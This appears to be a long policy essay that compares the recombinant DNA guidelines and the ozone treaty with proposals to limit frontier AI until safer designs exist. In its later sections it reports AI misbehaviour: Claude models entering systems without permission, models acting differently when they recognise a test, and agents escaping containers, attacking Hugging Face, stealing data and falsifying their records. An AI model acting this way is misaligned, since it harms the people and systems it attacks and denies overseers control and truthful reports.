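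Private companies were free to ignore the NIH guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Scientists lobbied hard against the harsher bills. The biologist Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that they "read like a narcotics bill". In January 1980 NIH added a procedure for companies that chose to comply, and by 1983, according to Talbot, 51 companies had registered their safety committees.

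Some towns went further than Congress. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to pause their P3 and P4 work while a board of residents studied it. The board included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom had known anything about the subject. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. One required all P3 work, whoever paid for it, to use a weakened strain. Such strains had become available by the time the council agreed in February 1977, so the requirement was practical.

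The gap for private firms probably mattered less than it would have in another industry. The government funded most of this research, and companies had reason to fear a law if they behaved badly. A field funded mostly by companies could not rely on grant conditions in the same way.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules in January 1979

In April 1977, within months of his strain's certification, Curtiss announced that he no longer thought the strain was necessary for most purposes. He wrote that putting foreign DNA into K-12 "offers no danger whatsoever to any human being", and that he had come to this conclusion reluctantly. His change of mind impressed other scientists because he had first held the opposite view and had spent two years working on the strain.

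In June about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on *E. coli*. They agreed unanimously that the laboratory strain K-12 was harmless and that inserting DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. A bacterium needs many traits working together to cause an epidemic, and decades in the laboratory had left K-12 unable to live in the gut. Berg and Cohen pointed out that by then scientists had published more than 200 recombinant DNA studies and grown hundreds of billions of altered bacteria without any sign of harm.

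The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted the experiments that seemed least dangerous and lowered the containment level for most others. Most work needed only P1 or P2 containment, and P3 was mainly for DNA from sources that caused disease or made toxins.

This relaxation rested mostly on the evidence about ordinary K-12. NIH allowed many experiments to go ahead in that strain, so chi-1776 turned out to be largely unnecessary, even though it worked as a substitute. If NIH had loosened the rules because chi-1776 was safe, it would have kept requiring chi-1776 and relaxed the laboratory requirements instead.

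Chi-1776 did let scientists begin work on mammalian genes in 1977, while the general rules stayed as they were. Weakened bacteria were also needed to test the original fear. NIH scientists put the complete DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into a weakened strain, inside a P4 laboratory, and gave the bacteria to mice. In March 1978 a court rejected a lawsuit seeking to stop the experiment. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus, but the results appeared in 1979, too late to have had much influence on the revision.

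### A cheap precaution or a needless delay?

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, defends the rules in his December 2000 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Scientists in 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm, but they knew that work with infectious microbes and tumour viruses had endangered laboratory staff. Walters thinks the episode set the field back by two or three years at most, and that scientists earned trust by raising the danger before anyone was hurt. The philosopher Daniel Callahan had argued at the 1976 hearing that researchers have a duty to do no harm but no duty to do a particular experiment, so people worried about the risks should get the benefit of the doubt.

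The guidelines probably also made researchers safer from ordinary infections, whether or not the feared dangers of recombinant DNA were real. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that many of the early gene-splicers had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs. Some still transferred virus cultures by mouth.

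The opposing view is that the precautions were out of proportion from the start. The geneticist Lederberg (1977) wrote to Fredrickson that by the same logic a hospital should keep every patient with an undiagnosed infection under P2 containment. Fredrickson conceded that the molecular biologists who drafted the rules should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The 1976 draft already cited experiments in which volunteers swallowed billions of K-12 cells and the bacteria did not usually settle in the gut. But living cells had passed through the volunteers, and nobody had measured how often they might transfer their plasmids to other bacteria there. The Falmouth meeting resolved more questions than the feeding tests could, though it probably could have been held earlier.

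Dividing the delay by date makes the two readings easier to reconcile. Nearly 19 months passed between the Falmouth meeting and the new rules. If Walters's estimate of two or three years is right, a large part of the delay came after the experts had agreed that the main danger was not real. Some of that time went to questions the meeting had not settled, such as DNA from viruses and plant diseases. Much of the rest went to hearings, an environmental impact assessment and 136 pages of proposals in the government's official journal.

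The 1976 guidelines were to be reviewed at least once a year, and they let a scientist use lower containment once a particular piece of DNA had proved harmless. But they did not specify how NIH could change the rules themselves. This omission left the guidelines "practically frozen", as Fredrickson puts it, for two and a half years. Walters regards the omission as a bigger mistake than the initial strictness. The 1979 version included a procedure for making changes, and NIH then revised the rules about every three months. Anyone writing conditions for loosening a limit faces the same problem, and it would be harder to fix in an international agreement on AI.

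Strict rules also made it harder to find out whether they were needed. Fredrickson writes in his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Waiting is useful only if people learn in the meantime. Most of what they learned here came from experiments the rules still allowed, so a complete ban would have kept the danger hypothetical for much longer.

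The precautions probably did not keep the public calm, at least at first. Sydney Brenner, one of Asilomar's organisers, had wanted rules so tight that nobody could accuse scientists of serving themselves. According to Invention & Technology, this backfired, because people reasoned that work requiring a germ-warfare laboratory must be terrifying. Lawsuits and harsh bills followed. But when Cambridge residents were frightened, the guidelines gave the city's board something specific to examine and tighten, and the board let the research go on. Without the guidelines, it might well have chosen a ban.

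Opinions of Asilomar were still divided at its fiftieth anniversary. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as unwilling to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out. Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* is more critical, but credits the meeting with safety protocols that are still in force in the United States and have influenced rules worldwide. The framework has lasted much better than the disputed restrictions. For example, a University of Utah fact sheet tells researchers that, with some exceptions, they can now work with K-12 without registering the experiment or asking their safety committee to review it.

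## What would count as a safe substitute for powerful AI

NIH could specify a safer bacterium before anyone had made one, and Curtiss knew which defects to build into it. Nobody has written a comparable specification for AI. People who want to limit AI until something safer exists mean quite different things by "something safer", and these would meet different needs.

The argument is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The main fear is misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Scientists want discoveries from these systems, companies want them to do paid work, and governments want an advantage over their rivals, so a substitute that satisfied scientists might be useless to a military.

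### Narrow and tool-like systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would let developers keep building systems that are strong in one or two of these properties, but not in all three. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car acts without supervision but only drives. Such systems would be not-in-kind substitutes, because a drug company would get its protein structure from a specialised program instead of a general-purpose artificial researcher.

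In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) also propose leaving narrow AI legal everywhere, while a single international body works on anything more powerful. They expect the body to begin with narrow systems for particular scientific tasks, so its first results would be scientific advances building on those of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program. Member countries could share these results at almost no extra cost.

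Narrow tools are the most developed of the candidate substitutes, and some are already proven and cheap. They would meet many scientific needs, but they would be a poor replacement for a company that wants one system to read its contracts, repair its software and answer its customers. The boundary between tools and agents is also hard to enforce, because "tool" often describes how people use a model more than what the model is. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, by connecting it to other programs and feeding their results back to it. A narrow system can still be dangerous in its own field, for example if it designs toxins.

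### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, wants to build a system that predicts without acting. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, calls it Scientist AI. Developers first train today's models to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both steps can produce goals nobody chose, since human writing reflects human drives and a deceptive answer may win approval.

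*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Software first rewrites most of the training text so that "X is true" becomes "this author claimed X on this date". The main component, the Predictor, learns to explain why the author made the claim, and one possible explanation is that X is true. It then estimates how probable a statement is, given all the evidence. The Predictor's training never depends on what happens in the world after it answers, so the training doesn't favour answers that manipulate people.

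Before the system releases an answer, separate code uses the Predictor to estimate the odds of a specified harm with and without the answer. The code withholds the answer if the ratio of the two odds (strictly, the logarithm of that ratio) is above a set limit. For example, if the odds are 1 to 100 with the answer and 1 to 1,000 without it, the ratio is 10.

The main mathematical result is a bound:

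chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of possible Predictors that meet the training objective equally well. C is the most that training could multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, all understating the danger. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours such a pattern. Both claims are plausible, but the bound is reassuring only to the extent that they are true. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments that could test them.

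The bound does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the Predictor. It also measures danger by the available evidence, so an honest predictor trained on what chemists knew in 1930 would probably have rated CFCs as safe.

Scientist AI still exists mostly on paper. The 2026 paper states what the rewriting software must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to CAD 300 million for the work, according to LawZero. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the first working products are due for demonstration in 2027. They will first be used to monitor other companies' models and block actions that seem too risky, which is containment because the risky models stay in use.

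Scientist AI could supply hypotheses and honest forecasts as a research tool. But much of the commercial demand is for agents, so it would have to become more agentic to replace much of what companies sell. LawZero is now working on agentic versions, which the published safety argument does not cover.

### Mathematical guarantees

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never do a certain thing. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending such proofs to AI. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. The proof may show that an unacceptable outcome is impossible or only that its probability is below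 some figure.

Engineers know the physics of a chemical plant and can specify a maximum pressure for an AI that controls its valves. A general assistant's world model would have to include people, however, and nobody knows how to write "does no serious harm" as a formula.

In a related plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, researchers would extract the algorithm that an ordinary neural network has learned, then prove that the algorithm meets safety requirements. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a treaty could require this kind of progress before loosening its limits.

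AI has become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the verifier looks like much less of an obstacle than it did in 2024. This does not help much with the world model or the specification, and even a flawless proof guarantees nothing if the world model is wrong. The method is therefore still known only in outline for general AI. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted their international body to match existing models with a provably safe design before trying anything more capable, and to stop building if it could not. They conceded that the safer designs they knew of could not compete with ordinary models trained with more computing power.

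### General AI with better training

AI companies are trying to build a general system that reliably does what people intend. It would be close to a drop-in substitute, because customers could use it just as they use current models, and it is the only candidate that could meet nearly every need. Part of it already exists, since companies train their models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but whether the same methods will work on much more capable systems is disputed.

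The companies' own accounts of this are mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents during security tests run with some safeguards deliberately switched off. In three, Claude models got into real computer systems without permission, and in the fourth, a Claude model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blamed its operational security, but also two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

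Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates undetected, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely". The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment" for superintelligence.

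Interpretability researchers hope to check a model by looking inside it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that recent breakthroughs had given the field a real chance of success. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These changes make Tegmark and Omohundro's plan look less promising, because it depends on extracting the whole algorithm.

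Partial understanding has advanced faster. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the numbers that make up a model's internal state at a given moment. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. The pair is trained to rebuild them accurately. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although its answers did not mention this. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, researchers still have to confirm what they find by other means.

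Lindsey reports that Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that translate internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. But they are becoming more necessary, because an older safeguard, reading the reasoning a model writes out, may be getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

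### Doing without superintelligence

Nobody has superintelligence yet, so giving it up would take away only what it might have brought people later, not anything they use now. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio points out that most computing power goes into training future models instead of using existing ones for society's benefit. Some of the hoped-for gains could therefore come from using existing models better. How much people would still lose is a guess, but someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases would consider the loss serious, more like giving up refrigeration than hairspray.

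The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that even a well-aligned superintelligence might end with people handing over control to it. The only way he knows to avoid this is not to build one, since the other plans he knows of that would avoid it are at least as bad in some other way. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks people could stay in charge by monitoring AI systems closely and using aligned ones to hold back misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. If Mowshowitz is right, better alignment would not make superintelligence a safe substitute.

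### Replacing a thing or permitting it later

CFC-12 stayed banned after industry found other molecules or methods to replace it. To check compliance, an inspector only had to identify what was in the cylinder. The toxicity results for HFC-134a applied to every kilogram of it, whoever made it.

A permanent ban on superintelligence, with narrow tools in its place, would follow that pattern. Finke cites an earlier essay by Aguirre for the view that some levels of AI capability should never exist. But most proposed limits on AI development are meant to be temporary. In the simplest version, a treaty caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and raises the cap once a stated condition, which Finke calls a relaxation condition, is met. The law would then permit the kind of system it had prohibited, perhaps built by much the same method.

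The leading developers hold similar views. OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold (Vishal Mathur, 2026, *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone*). Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to meet a higher safety standard it set for itself.

| Candidate | Kind of substitute | Stage in late 2026 | What an inspector would have to establish |
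|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | Not-in-kind | In use for some tasks | That the system is narrow, or cannot act alone |
| Scientist AI | Not-in-kind, or containment when it guards other models | Mostly on paper | That its training followed the design and nobody has made it an agent |
| General AI with a mathematical guarantee | Near drop-in | On paper | That the proof describes the real world |
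| General AI with better training | Near drop-in | Partly proven for current models, unproven for superintelligence | That it will behave well in situations nobody has tested |
| No superintelligence | Doing without | Available now | That nobody is building one |

Two of the earlier cases are closer to this than ozone is. Congress banned only cars that emitted too much, and a carmaker could sell any model that passed the test. NIH restricted experiments with ordinary K-12 and later allowed most of them, once the evidence showed that the strain was harmless. In both cases, deciding what to allow required a judgement about safety, whereas CFCs could be identified by their chemistry.

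Such a judgement can go wrong in ways that identifying a molecule cannot. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that turned on full emissions controls only when it recognised an official test. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even though no one programmed them to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers can test a model in only a sample of possible situations, and that newer models are better at spotting artificial ones. Tests can also understate how well a model behaves. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative.

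OpenAI also warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A new model is therefore more like a new chemical than another batch of an old one, and needs its own safety evidence.

Developers waiting for permission also have a strong incentive to pass the test. Finke expects companies to put great effort into meeting a relaxation condition whether or not the risk has fallen, and notes that the conditions easiest to verify tend to be less accurate measures of risk. For instance, it is easy to verify that ten years have passed, but that is weak evidence that AI has become safe. A test for misalignment would also not rule out misuse, since a perfectly obedient model would obey someone planning an attack. Bengio says that even if researchers solved alignment, people might still use very powerful AI against one another.

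### The lead that states want

None of these substitutes gives a government a military and economic lead, which may be what it most wants from frontier AI. A refrigerator keeps food cold whatever the neighbours own, but a technology available to every country can't give any one of them a lead. Barkha Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. With gaps this small, a government may think it would lose by choosing a safer but weaker design. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that competition favours unsafe systems, because giving a model internet access and more computing power makes it both more capable and easier to sell.

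The usual reply is that a lead in systems nobody can control is worth little. If a state builds an AI that pursues its own ends, the state does not gain the AI's power, and being first does not protect the state. The lead also might not last, since others can steal models and copy methods, as Bengio points out.

This reply is strong for a superintelligence that escapes control but much weaker for current models. A model that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks is valuable even if it sometimes breaks its instructions. A state could therefore gain a real advantage from each new model until it reaches one it cannot control, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be. Amodei writes of AI's risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A government that believes this will expect to control the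 AI that gives it a lead, and will not accept the reply without evidence that control is likely to fail.

But governments want a lead partly because they fear a rival will get one. A limit that bound every rival equally would address that fear without any new technology, as long as each government could tell that the others were complying.

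## Whether powerful AI should be limited before it can be made safe

Hardly any existing law limits what an AI developer may build. People who want such a limit disagree about whether to stop the most advanced work or only slow it down. Opponents of a limit expect it to do more harm than good, or to let China take the lead.

### What binds developers in December 2026

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have laws on frontier AI. Amodei, whose company supported all three, classes them as transparency laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law takes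 effect the same day and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws require developers to disclose information and submit to checks, but they don't cap what a developer may train.

Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to limiting development, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures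 would take 18 months to start.

The government has already imposed a binding limit on frontier AI without any of these bills, and with no safe substitute ready. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems, and later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the magazine Persuasion that Anthropic then had to disable both. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that they were unavailable worldwide for 18 days and returned on 1 July. Nobody could have built a safer model in that time, so whatever changed was presumably in the safeguards around the models or in the government's terms.

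The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

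### The case for prohibition now

In October 2025 scientists, politicians and religious leaders called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64 per cent in agreement and 5 per cent in favour of the status quo.

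Miotti gives the reasoning in an essay in Persuasion. Engineers do not know how AI systems work, because they grow them from data instead of writing them line by line, and research into controlling them is falling further behind. Even if one scientist learned how to make superintelligence safe, another company or country could still build an unsafe version. This last point should persuade even people who are optimistic about alignment, and the ozone record supports it, since manufacturers in much of the world kept using CFCs in spray cans for years after safe propellants existed.

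Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out what a ban would involve. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Some public models had already exceeded that cap, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

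A rough calculation shows why the chip limit is so low. An H100 can manage something like 10^15 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the cap in

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds

or about two years. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After three years of such progress, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in under four weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, which Scher and colleagues concede is "normally a bad idea".

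They acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and governments regulate nuclear power strictly over risks hundreds of times less likely. The 10 per cent figure is an opinion rather than a measurement, but the argument would still hold if the figure were much lower, provided the ban did not create comparable dangers.

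### The case for slowing down or setting conditions

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason is that AI has begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, so progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The other is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the largest online library of AI models, earlier that year. According to Trager (2026), about 1,200 agents escaped their containers and took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They set up a message board to plan the attack, stole private information and falsified records of their actions.

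Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to doing this. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Finally, the United States would seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay, because authoritarian states might build it first and because he believes that companies can build it safely.

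Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking for the tools to pace development. Others distrust Anthropic's motives for wanting a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company is winning the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pace, but a weak reason to reject a limit. DuPont also had mixed motives for backing a freeze on CFCs, and its support still helped the treaty.

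*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which any developer training a model above a set amount of computation would have to let government safety institutes test it during development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to pause the work. The rules would ideally cover military models too. The thresholds suggested in other proposals the paper surveys range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and nobody knows where in that range models become dangerous.

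Their plan has a more serious difficulty. They want institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but they also report the British institute's view that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. An institute that took both points seriously might never approve a model, which would turn the conditional treaty into a prohibition. If it approved models anyway, it would be relying on weaker evidence than the treaty seems to promise. Scholefield and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers could present a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that the risk is below a set level, but someone would still have to choose that level.

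Trager, who co-directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager proposed a standards body that governments could set up within months, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. A short paragraph in a 1989 summit declaration created the task force. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators are adequate, without inspecting banks itself, and lists the countries that fall short. Banks avoid the listed countries, so governments have a strong reason to comply. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

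An AI version of the Montreal Protocol could require governments to order outside safety tests and to allow AI to improve itself only under strict supervision. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. The limits would become binding when each country wrote them into law, much as countries did with the protocol. The weakness is that members could easily check a country's laws, but would struggle to check whether a secretive laboratory obeyed them.

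### The case against limiting first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and repair harm, instead of trying to keep powerful AI from spreading. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the main defence in email filters. They argue that limits on who may build AI would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper, and would leave the technology with a few companies, so that one company's failure could affect everyone.

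This is a strong argument about misuse and gradual harms. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because those agents were already running inside the company that made them and did not have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt them. Scher and colleagues add that attack may take fewer resources than defence for some weapons, including biological ones. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have a period in which AI can find weaknesses that nobody has repaired.

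The Trump administration's objection is that China would not stop. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the president answered Amodei, "Whoever wins AI wins." At the United Nations in September, the president also rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Lee explains the reasoning more fully in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*. AI affects industry, science and military power at once, and by March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent. Lee describes a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would gain from shared safeguards, but whichever slowed alone would fall behind.

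Whether it is one depends on how dangerous the technology is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lead is worth 10 to a state and falling behind is worth −10. Suppose also that one reckless developer anywhere is enough to cause a disaster that hurts both states. The table shows a state's expected payoff if its expected loss from such a disaster is 4, and if it is 15.

| What happens | Expected loss from disaster: 4 | Expected loss from disaster: 15 |
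|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival stops | 6 | −5 |
| It stops, the rival builds | −14 | −25 |
| Both build | −4 | −15 |

If the danger is smaller, a state does better by building whether or not its rival builds, which is Lee's dilemma. If the danger is larger, a state should stop if it is confident that its rival has stopped, and build only if it is not. Miotti's claim that no country has an interest in building superintelligence, even for its own use, belongs in the right-hand column, where the danger is larger. In that case the two governments do not have to like each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that they need only shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. So the administration and its critics disagree about China partly because they disagree about how large the danger is.

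It is also questionable whether China is racing for dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies promoted the idea, often to avoid regulation or win military contracts, and cites evidence that it misrepresents China's priorities. But China could refuse a limit even if it does not seek dominance. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China has been catching up and is adding electricity supply faster than the United States, so a slowdown would lock in its current position just as its advantages began to matter. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering.

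### Would a limit help safety research or starve it?

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models could not deceive anyone or carry out a plan. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk, so on his view a limit in 2026 would not come too early.

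Some researchers hope that stronger AI will solve alignment, in which case a limit would delay the solution. Scher and colleagues doubt this because the first systems able to do alignment research might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on. They also want to allow decades for the work if necessary, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

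Fredrickson concluded that the recombinant DNA rules had made it harder to find out whether the experiments were dangerous. A long ban on training large AI models could create a similar problem. Under the 2025 draft, researchers could still examine existing models, but they could not train a large new one to see whether a better method worked. Private funding might also disappear. Chemical companies searched for CFC substitutes because they expected to sell them within a few years, but an AI company has no such prospect under a ban that may last for decades. Governments would have to pay for most of the research.

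A slowdown of a year or two avoids most of these problems, since researchers already have plenty of AI misbehaviour to explain and companies would still expect to sell the next model. The case for a much longer halt has to rest on the danger AI poses, because a long halt would be hard to defend as the quickest way to learn how to make AI safe.

### Can inspectors count computation as they counted chemicals?

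A frontier data centre is easier to find than a small chemical plant. It can use as much power as a small city, and the Federation of American Scientists has followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images, as Miotti notes. Customs and financial records can reveal large purchases of chips. Scholefield and colleagues consider such records the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing and then inspections, with devices built into the chips last.

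Inspectors who find the building still don't know what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, since remote methods are immature. Singer, in the article with Leicht, calls the science of verification "nascent". A CFC factory was simpler to check, because an inspector needed to know little more than what it made and how much.

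Ozone inspectors can also detect violations by measuring the air, a check that AI inspectors will not have because a secret training run leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of CFC-11 were rising again, years after production should have ended, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

Supporters of a ban more often compare AI with nuclear weapons, which also need a large and traceable industry. International inspectors already visit nuclear sites in most countries, so intrusive checks are possible even between enemies. But research cuts the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability to a third every year, and nothing similar happens with the uranium needed for a bomb. An agreement on AI would have to keep lowering its threshold or suppress that research. Unlike nuclear agreements, the 1972 convention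 banning biological weapons has no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it. The chemical weapons treaty is better in this respect, because a member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

This suggests governments could probably police a cap on the largest training runs now if they let inspectors in. Policing research would be much harder, even though Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these people and reward whistleblowers, but in AI, as in chemistry, ideas are easier to hide than facilities.

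### How few have to agree?

There are few enough leading developers to negotiate together. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia resisted it. Leicht warns that a single large defector would leave the world facing almost as much risk. American companies might also break competition law by agreeing to slow down. The ozone panels solved this problem by giving engineers from rival companies legal protection.

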